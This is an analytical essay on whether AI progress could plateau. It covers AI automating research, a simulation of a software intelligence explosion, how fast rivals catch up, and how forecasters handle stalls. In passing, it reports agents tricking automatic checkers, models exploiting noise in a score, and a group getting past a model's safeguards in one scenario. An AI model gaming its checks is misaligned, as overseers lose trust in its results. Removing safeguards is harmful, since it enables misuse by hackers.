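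Parts of it already seem to be improving. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test where an agent must work out the thermal properties of an unknown material. The agent can design only four further experiments, and the simulator it relies on may be wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their default settings. This is a narrower skill than choosing a research question, because someone else has set the goal and knows the answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two strongest models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and neither met the organisation's standard for its own employees.

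### Needed today, or needed in principle?

All of this suggests that AI research benefits from people today, but it is harder to say how much. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in the field, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Those few decisions could still matter a lot, since even a change as important as the switch to Transformers would have counted as one decision.

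People's share of the work may shrink. Impagliazzo told AFP that researchers used to do both the solving and the less glamorous verifying and explaining, and that AI now looks likely to take most of the solving, leaving people the rest "until next year". Anthropic has already published a proof that it said no human mathematician had checked, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. It named an internal Claude model as the author of the proof, which was of Valiant's conjecture, a 47-year-old problem about the limits of calculation. The team at Physical Superintelligence wants AI to move on from settling known conjectures to posing new questions.

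The fictional claim requires people to be necessary in principle. The machines in the fiction stop inventing because they lack something that further training or experience could never give them. The failures of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 can't show that all machines must lack it, because they involve only particular models in mid-2026. Čapek's robots faced a task much like Epoch AI's when they tried and failed to rediscover a formula that people had once known. Sol would have struggled with it too, but GPT-6 Astra or its successors might not.

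Frey's argument doesn't establish it either. People acquire unwritten know-how by practising and by watching others, and a robot could in principle do the same. The obstacles he names are privacy law and uncooperative workers, and neither would apply in a city of androids.

It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that AI might become excellent at research within the current approach but never find the next one. Progress would then level off once the current approach stopped yielding improvements. In *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity*, an April 2026 interview published by the World Economic Forum, Frey said that the era of progress through more data and compute was gradually ending and that AI needed new ideas. In May, Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that there was little evidence that AI could have insights big enough to change a field. The later refutation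 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may be such an insight, but it answered a question that people had already asked. There is still no well-documented case of an AI opening up a new field by asking a question that nobody had thought of.

Such insights are rare among people as well, so their absence from a year or two of AI research is weak evidence. Researchers could test for them directly by extending Epoch AI's method to larger ideas. They could train a strong model only on text from before 2017, for example, and ask it for a design as good as the Transformer. There may be too little text from before that date to train a model as strong as today's, and a success would show only that a machine could have made one particular leap. Repeated failures by models that were superhuman at everything else would be the first real evidence for the fictional claim.

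## How far could a surge go, and would the leader keep its lead?

If AI took over AI research and progress surged, AI's abilities would eventually level off, quite possibly far above human ability. The most detailed simulation of such a surge gives it about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one. The leading company would pull further ahead during the surge, but it could lose most of that lead within months of reaching a limit that its rivals can also reach.

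### Simulating a surge

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) simulates what happens after an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company's stock of chips never grows after that. "Software" means every source of progress other than compute, so it includes data. An improvement counts as a doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers.

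The simulation then applies one formula over and over:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to research, and p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Davidson and Houlden represent a ceiling by lowering r by the same amount after each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do.

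| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The immediate speed-up is far less than 900-fold because the researchers share the same chips and partly duplicate each other's work. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined speed-up of 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

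With the middle values, most of the surge comes from this initial jump. Software progress that is eight times as fast gives eight years' worth of software progress in a year. That equals about four years of overall AI progress, because Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress and compute with the other half. Feedback adds little, because r falls to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. At that point the pace is about 1.3 times what it was just after the jump, and it then declines.

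A higher r makes the feedback much more important. The table shows the formula's results for three values of r, with the other inputs at their middle values.

| r at the start | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 1.5 |
| 1.2 | about 4 |
| 2.4 | about 10 |

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. More than three years of progress fitted into one year in about 60% of runs, and into four months in about 40%. For more than ten years of progress, the figures were about 20% and 10%. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. Three years is the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, and between that version and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

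In reality, AI would take over research gradually. A version of the simulation that allows for this gives about the same chance of three years of progress in one year, but raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 18% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think the rise comes from that version's more generous inputs. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model barely changes the results.

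### How efficient could learning become?

The distance to the ceiling is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden measure it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), starting from the human brain. They estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, it will be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. They widen this to a range of two to six because both figures are uncertain.

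People are not the most efficient learners possible either, so Davidson and Houlden estimated how much better a system could do.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized system | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
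| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives almost 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives almost 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

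The first row reflects how little data people learn from, given the size of their brains. A person who takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years gets about a billion pieces, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. (A second of sight and sound holds more than a token does, so the real gap is smaller.) The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections that change as it learns. A common rule for language models is to use about 20 tokens of training data for each adjustable number. By that rule, a brain would need two million times as much data as a person gets. A smaller system trained on more data might therefore match a brain while using four or five orders of magnitude less computing. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and this row accounts for more than a third of the high estimate.

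### Objections to the inputs

Davidson answered critics in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a version of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked why the range for a better learning algorithm stopped at 30 times instead of 300 or three million, when the known laws of physics hardly constrain it. Davidson agreed that this estimate was "especially ungrounded". He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess.

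He then raised the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16 and reran the simulation. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points. A poor guess about the ceiling therefore matters mainly for the most extreme surges, because a moderate surge would be over, or at least slowing, well before the ceiling limited it.

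The same reader worried that such a formal model would make guesses look like evidence. Davidson replied that writing out the formula lets other people put in their own numbers. Both points are fair, and the 60% is best read as a careful summary of what two researchers believed in 2025.

Like Tadepalli, another reader objected to counting a smarter researcher as many ordinary ones. Davidson responded by measuring how much a slightly better researcher adds and assuming that each further step adds the same proportion. If one step makes progress 1.5 times as fast, five steps make it 7.6 times as fast. No one can check this assumption beyond the human range. Even within that range, his inputs implied that ten times as much effective training compute makes AI researchers four times as productive, while a rough check against survey answers gave only 2.2 times. The gap suggests the simulated surge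 may be too strong.

Data is a more serious problem. Much past progress came from using up existing text, and even a million AI researchers couldn't find another supply as large as the internet. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model, and of most thinking about the subject. He expects AI systems to write their own exercises and build their own practice environments, which could teach useful skills more directly than web pages do.

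Assuming a fixed stock of chips skews the estimate in the opposite direction, since companies would keep buying more during a surge. Davidson estimated that the extra chips might make the later part of the surge two or three times as fast, without making it go much further before slowing.

### A plateau far above people

AI would already be superhuman in one sense before the simulated surge began. Each system would think 30 times as fast as an expert, doing a year's thinking in about 12 days, and the company would have 30 of these systems for each researcher it used to employ.

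Suppose the ceiling is six orders of magnitude away, at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. That is about 20 doublings of efficiency. Each doubling has recently added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so 20 would add about 90. Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points, so AI would level off about eleven such steps above the first system able to do all AI research, if the index still meant anything that far up. Davidson and Houlden, using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, describe a millionfold gain more concretely. The company would go from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers to 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before. The gap in ability between each of them and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and an average one.

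There is no particular reason for the ceiling to be close to human ability. A brain has to run on about 20 watts, and its signals travel slowly. It also came from evolution, which searches blindly and can get stuck with bad designs. In the giraffe, for instance, one nerve runs down the neck and back up, ending near where it started. Engineers, unlike evolution, can start again with a different design.

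Better chips would raise the ceiling further. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, caps ordinary computing at about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That leaves room for a gain of more than six orders of magnitude, though the current kind of chip could probably deliver only two. Covering much more of the Earth with solar panels and giving AI a larger share of the electricity could add about five more orders of magnitude.

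These figures show where progress would have to stop, but it could become very slow long before then. With r at 0.6, the simulated surge produces only a year and a half of progress in its first year and less in every year after. People would then see something like a plateau even though nearly all of the possible improvement remained.

### Does more intelligence keep bringing more power?

A system could also keep getting smarter while each gain in intelligence brought less benefit. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* considers it quite plausible that automated research would far surpass human experts, but questions the further assumption that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back.

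Some tasks have a limit that people have already reached. Two careful children will always draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them. It also couldn't call a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time. But chance limits single events much more than long series, so a tiny improvement in judgement can be worth a lot if it is used often enough. A trader with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet has a more than 99.99% chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets.

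Chaos is harder to get around. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If the error doubles every two days, measuring today's weather twice as accurately adds two days of useful forecasts, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds only about 20. Each extra day therefore takes a larger improvement in measurement than the one before, however clever the forecaster. But people want forecasts mostly to avoid damage, and a superintelligence that couldn't predict a flood might still design a cheap and effective flood barrier.

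Experiments take time no matter who designs them. If a new drug needs one year of design and a five-year trial, designing it instantly makes the project only 1.2 times as fast. Intelligence helps more by reducing the number of failed trials. If one in ten of a company's drugs works, it needs ten trials on average for each success, which take 50 years if run one after another. If half of them work, it needs two trials, which take ten years. Once nearly every drug works, better judgement can save few further trials, and each drug still takes five years to test.

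The practical value of intelligence probably levels off in many individual tasks, though at very different heights. It is much less clear that it levels off overall, because a superintelligence could shift its effort to tasks where more intelligence still helped, including finding ways to speed up experiments. A small edge can also decide a contest. A chess program that is slightly better than another will win most of the games that aren't drawn, even if both are far better than any person. For companies and governments competing over AI, the gap between their systems may matter more than how capable those systems are.

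### Two developers six months apart

Imagine two AI companies with equal numbers of chips. Each triples its algorithmic efficiency every year, and the follower always reaches a given level six months after the leader. Tripling is close to the historical rate of about 2.8-fold a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found for 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*.

At any moment, the leader is ahead by the amount that efficiency grows in six months:

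lead = 3^0.5, or about 1.7 times

The lead stays at 1.7 as long as growth is steady. The table compares this with two other cases. In the middle column, growth speeds up after month 6, so the leader's efficiency triples in the next six months and grows ninefold in the six after that. In the last column, the leader reaches a ceiling at month 12.

| Month | Lead with steady growth | Lead with accelerating growth | Lead with a ceiling |
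|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 1.7 times | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 18 | 1.7 times | 9 times | none |

The follower is at most six months behind in every column, but the size of the lead this delay gives the leader varies. If the accelerating leader reached the ceiling at month 18, its ninefold lead would be gone by month 24. A surge followed by a plateau would therefore give the leader a large but brief advantage.

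A slowdown without a ceiling also shrinks the lead, but less abruptly. In the earlier example where r was 0.5, efficiency rose by the same amount each year and reached 11 times its starting level after ten years. A follower six months behind would then be at 10.5 times that level, leaving the leader about 5% ahead.

This assumes that the leader and its rival face the same ceiling and have the same chips. If a company had ten times as many chips as its rival and both reached the same limit on efficiency, it could still run ten times as many AI workers. Chip supply would matter more to the competition once software progress ended. And some algorithms work best at large scale, so the company with fewer chips might not reach the same ceiling.

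### How quickly rivals catch up

Following is easier than leading because the follower knows that a result is possible and often has a rough idea how the leader got it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, much faster than the threefold rate Ho and colleagues found for earlier years. At the threefold rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need about two years to match one of the leader's models. At MIRI's rates, it would need seven to ten months.

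Observed gaps are about that long or shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best proprietary models with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several well-known open-weight models released since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

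Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag for open models behind the frontier of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The lag in hacking skills was six to seven months by October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in most of 2025. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14.

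Public tests may make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because followers can tune their models to those tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released. Even so, the lag has stayed at months rather than years through very rapid progress, much as in the steady column of the table.

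Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways companies with less compute can keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training their models on the output of the leaders' models (distillation). Copying can be quick. A small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Distillation probably helps the most, by cutting the compute a follower needs several-fold. But only invention could take a follower past the leader, and companies with more compute probably have the advantage there, since they can test more ideas and pay more for talent.

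### Making a lead last

A leader can slow its rivals by keeping its best models to itself or offering them only to chosen customers, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. By late 2026 some companies were taking milder steps. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, while the American government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. It estimates that together these measures could widen China's lag to nine months. A leader that withholds its models loses sales revenue, which it may need to pay for chips.

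The leader can also use the models it withholds for its own research. Suppose a new model doubles the leader's pace, and the follower is six months behind. By the time the follower has built its own version, the leader will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, so its lead in capability will have doubled. After that, both move at the new pace and the gap stops growing. The lead keeps growing only if the leader gains something the follower doesn't get six months later, such as more chips.

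A temporary lead is most valuable if the leader uses it to gain advantages that are slow to copy. During a surge, it could design better chips, sign long contracts for electricity and factory space, or win customers who would find it expensive to switch. A government could use a short lead in military technology to stop a rival from catching up at all. These advantages could outlast a plateau in software, but a better algorithm would probably stop being an advantage once rivals worked it out.

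### What could make AI worse?

The most plausible causes of a decline are a loss of working hardware, money or up-to-date knowledge. Model collapse is another plausible cause, but it would spoil only new models.

Chips wear out, and if a company lost a tenth of its remaining chips every year and couldn't replace them, it would have 59% left after five years and 12% after twenty. It would have to serve fewer customers and run fewer AI researchers, but its best model would stay as capable as ever until there were too few chips to run it. Efficiency gains of about 11% a year would cancel the loss. The hardware needed to reach a given level of capability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

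If investors withdrew, companies would cut back on training new models but could keep running the old ones, which costs far less than training. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A bankrupt company's creditors would have a strong incentive to sell its models to someone who would keep running them. Prices might rise if investors had been subsidising them, and some users would then lose access.

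Outdated knowledge is a slower problem. A model trained in 2026 has no information about later laws, software or events, and attackers would eventually learn its weaknesses. It would get worse at current tasks even though the model itself had not changed. Letting it search recent documents fixes part of this, and some further training on new material fixes more. Both are much easier than building a new model from scratch, so a serious decline of this kind would happen only if developers neglected their models for years.

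Companies and governments can also withdraw models deliberately. The owner of a proprietary model can change it or switch it off. But nobody can take back an open-weight model, as AISI points out, because people can copy and share it. Open-weight models therefore limit how far the available AI could decline. If every proprietary model had vanished on 3 December 2026, the best score on the index that Raschka used would have dropped from 368 to 337, which AI had first reached at the beginning of September. The world would have lost about three months of progress by that measure, and perhaps most of a year by the private benchmarks, along with whatever the leading companies had not yet released.

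Saved models are no use without machines to run them. For AI to fall back by many years, a war or other disaster would have to destroy much of the world's computing equipment and stop people from making more. Even then, the survivors could resume from the saved models once they had working chips, without repeating the research that produced them.

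## How do forecasters treat a plateau?

Forecasters rarely put a probability on a plateau, and the plateaus they describe nearly always come before AI surpasses people. Some write scenarios in which progress stops. Others ask experts about a future with slow progress, or run simulations and look at the slowest results. AI has beaten most of their forecasts in recent years, but that is better evidence of how well they forecast than of when chips, data or ideas will run short.

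### Scenarios in which progress stops

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives one of the fullest accounts of a plateau. Its Plateau scenario opens in mid-2025. Developers soon run out of good web text, and synthetic data turns out to be costly and ineffective. They train agents by trial and error against automatic checkers, but the agents learn to trick the checkers, and every field needs its own checker. Investors lose interest as the economy weakens. In 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the compute of any public model.

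The story then has two endings. In one, the run brings only modest gains, AI stocks crash, and by 2029 AI is just another useful tool. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, a research collective gets past its safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions that spread online. Only the first ending is a lasting plateau, and in it AI levels off well short of general intelligence. The Centre gives no probability for either ending.

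By late 2026, some of this seemed to be happening. Gains had been fastest in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI had found models exploiting noise in a score. But the shortage of money had not happened, and capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, sets out four scenarios and gives each a rule for AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI could complete half the time. The table shows the time horizons for each scenario. The third figure is calculated from the rule, and days and months are counted in 24-hour days.

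| Scenario | Rule | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | The horizon doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | The horizon doubles every seven months | about a month |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | more than a month |

Hobbs and colleagues considered all four plausible but declined to say how likely each was. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between the second and the third, though some thought a stall was possible. The main argument for a stall is that current training methods may have limits that more compute can't overcome. The main argument against it is that some useful new algorithms will probably appear within five years, as they have in the past.

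The software figures went out of date almost immediately. Hobbs and colleagues started from GPT-5, which in August 2025 could manage tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes. Under all four rules, the horizon would have been about four hours six months later. But METR's figure for February 2026, the month the paper came out, was about 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Estimates that high are imprecise because few test tasks take people that long. Even so, AI would now have to get worse at software to match the stall scenario. A stall is still possible in other abilities, such as self-driving, where the time a car could go without human help had been doubling only every 20 months.

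The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, did not include a stall among its three trajectories for AI. In the slowest, AI keeps improving at a reduced rate and in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. The office declined to estimate how likely each trajectory is.

*Preparing for the Age of AI*, an outlook from the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, is an exception. In August 2026 the institute gave a plateau a 5% chance over the next 36 months, against 50% for steady progress and 45% for acceleration. "Plateau" here means that AI improves only marginally on the best models of 2026, mainly in cost, speed and reliability. The institute based its 5% judgement on signals such as benchmark scores and investment. It says that in a plateau, scores on ARC-AGI-2, puzzles meant to defeat memorisation, would stagnate below 50%, but the same page already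 lists a best score of 84.6%.

### The slow answer in a survey

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform much. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert's figures were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid.

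The institute asked each expert what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, so these figures are not the probabilities of each outcome. An expert who felt sure of moderate progress might still expect 28% of colleagues to call it slow. Even a 28% probability of slow progress would overstate the chance of a plateau, because AI would still be improving.

A better number comes from a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The other 20% covers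 every way it could fail to happen before 2100, including a permanent plateau, a ban, a catastrophe, and a panel that can't agree.

The median forecasts in the same survey imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, though nobody labelled it as one. When the survey began in April 2026, AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months, but didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes less than one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would take two and a half years or more.

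The two medians come from separate questions, so any single expert may not have held this view. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected eight hours by 2028, and the public expected it by 2037. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which nearly matched the experts' forecast for December. At the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used, eight hours would follow about six months later.

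### The late tail of a simulation

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. The project also maintains a simulation, which it runs many times with different assumptions. The simulation's closest equivalent to a plateau is the group of runs in which a milestone arrives very late or never.

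The main milestone is the Automated Coder. An AI system qualifies when the leading company would sooner fire all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's mid-2026 revision, explains a simple way to estimate when that will happen. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity to track is uplift minus 1:

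months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put present uplift at 2, final uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. On those figures, reaching the final uplift takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

Under the formula, for the Automated Coder to arrive after January 2035 with the other two numbers unchanged, the doubling time would have to be about two years. Uplift still grows exponentially even with that severe slowdown, so a model of this form can delay a milestone by decades but cannot represent a complete stop. The full simulation is more flexible, partly because it lets the growth of compute and human labour slow in later years.

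The full simulation gives the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. One of the three authors thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That leaves a chance of roughly 10% to 20% that it arrives after January 2035 or never. The reasons the authors mention for lengthening the forecasts include data that synthetic text can't replace and AI that is less useful because it can't be trusted. The forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude a plateau that governments impose.

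### Stalls after AI surpasses people

| Forecast | What stands for a stall | Probability | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Plateau scenario | none given | before AI surpasses people |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Stalls scenario | none given | before |
| appliedAI Institute | Plateau projection | 5% within three years | before |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No agreed general intelligence by 2100 | 20% | before |
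| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | No Automated Coder by January 2035 | just over 10%, or 20% | before |

None of these numbers is the probability that a superintelligence runs out of innovation. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give a 5% chance to a stall in the next three years and a 95% chance to a ceiling far above human ability. Anyone who quotes the 5% against the fictional claim, or the 20% in support of it, is using a forecast about a different event.

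Some forecasters come closer to considering a plateau after superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, and they describe superintelligence as a variant of their fastest scenario, but they don't consider what would happen after superintelligence. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at AI research by 2027. This question covers what happens after AI catches up with people, at least in one field, but a "no" could mean anything from progress at twice the old speed to a complete stop.

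Davidson and Houlden's simulation includes a ceiling above human ability, though they had to guess its height. In some runs of Tadepalli's simulation, feedback is too weak to speed up progress, but those runs end in a slowdown.

The gap has practical causes. Most of these scenarios are for governments, which have to plan for the next few years. The available measurements are also limited. Hobbs and colleagues stop their projections at month-long tasks because they think time horizons stop being a useful measure beyond that.

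### Stalls that people predicted

In a 1952 essay, the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein drew human achievement as a rising curve with four possible futures. In the first, progress levels off at once. In the second, it levels off gradually as returns diminish. In the third, it continues in a straight line, and in the fourth, it keeps getting steeper. Heinlein thought common sense led people to expect one of the first two, but that only the fourth fitted the facts. Damien Broderick reprinted the graph in 2012 when writing about the technological singularity, an idea the graph clearly anticipated.

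Heinlein counted the speed of transport as one kind of achievement. Passenger aircraft got faster from about 1930, but their speed levelled off at around 500 knots after 1960 because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Hobbs and colleagues use this as their historical example of a stall. But computing stayed close to Heinlein's fourth curve for decades. Plotting "progress" as a single line hid the fact that its parts could develop differently.

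Predictions of a stall in modern AI have mostly failed. In March 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger models were not gaining real understanding, that the steady improvement with scale was an observed pattern that might stop, and that AI needed to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. On a test of PhD-level science questions, AI scored barely better than guessing in 2023 and better than human experts by 2025.

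Part of Marcus's argument holds up better than his title. Developers got this far by adding training in step-by-step reasoning, rather than by enlarging the same models, and some of the best results in mathematics came from combining a neural network with Lean, which follows explicit rules.

The next wave of predictions of a plateau came in 2025, when OpenAI released two disappointing models. GPT-4.5 was its largest model yet and cost $150 per million tokens of output, against $10 for the older GPT-4o. In blind comparisons, users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, and they did not prefer GPT-5 either when it came out in August. Many commentators concluded that making models bigger had stopped working.

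Other measurements gave a different picture:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for school pupils | 42% | 99.6% |
| Expert-level science questions | 70% | 86% |
| Length of coding task completed 80% of the time | 2 minutes | 26 minutes |

Hobbs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Users missed GPT-4o's warmer tone, and few of them needed to solve competition problems. GPT-5 also cost about the same to use as GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have been aiming for a cheap model instead of the largest possible one, in which case GPT-5 didn't test whether making models larger still improved them.

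In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that Epoch AI dates the start of a *faster* trend in its capabilities index to early 2024, around when people began saying that AI had hit a "wall" because training on more text had stopped producing gains.

Narrower predictions have fared badly too. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks one forecaster's list of ten things AI probably wouldn't do by the end of the year. One was to play a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. By June, Fable had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, and the forecaster accepted that this prediction seemed to have failed.

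### Scoring the forecasts

Todd made a broader check in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly every group had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

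Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two passed $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year. Models reached 94% by September.

The expert panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), shows the same tendency over a longer period. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. By November 2026, AI had helped to settle two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert correctly considered this more likely than not, but an expert who expected it to take only a year would have given a much higher chance for 2040.

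*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Its authors estimate that by mid-2026 events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

The results for specific predictions are more mixed. The forecasters think they were right that early 2026 would be about the automation of coding. They had put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was about four months. In the scenario the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but this had not happened. The leading American companies were also less secure than in the scenario, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. The forecasters now believe that AI was helping programmers less at the start of 2025 than they had assumed, which accounts for some of the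 shortfall.

Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He says the team accepted a less probable story so that it could include more detail. Lifland's own median for a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder was 2030.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that the authors have since moved their dates twice, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Three months of evidence moved the date by more than a year, so the forecast is fragile, and a few weak model releases could move it back.

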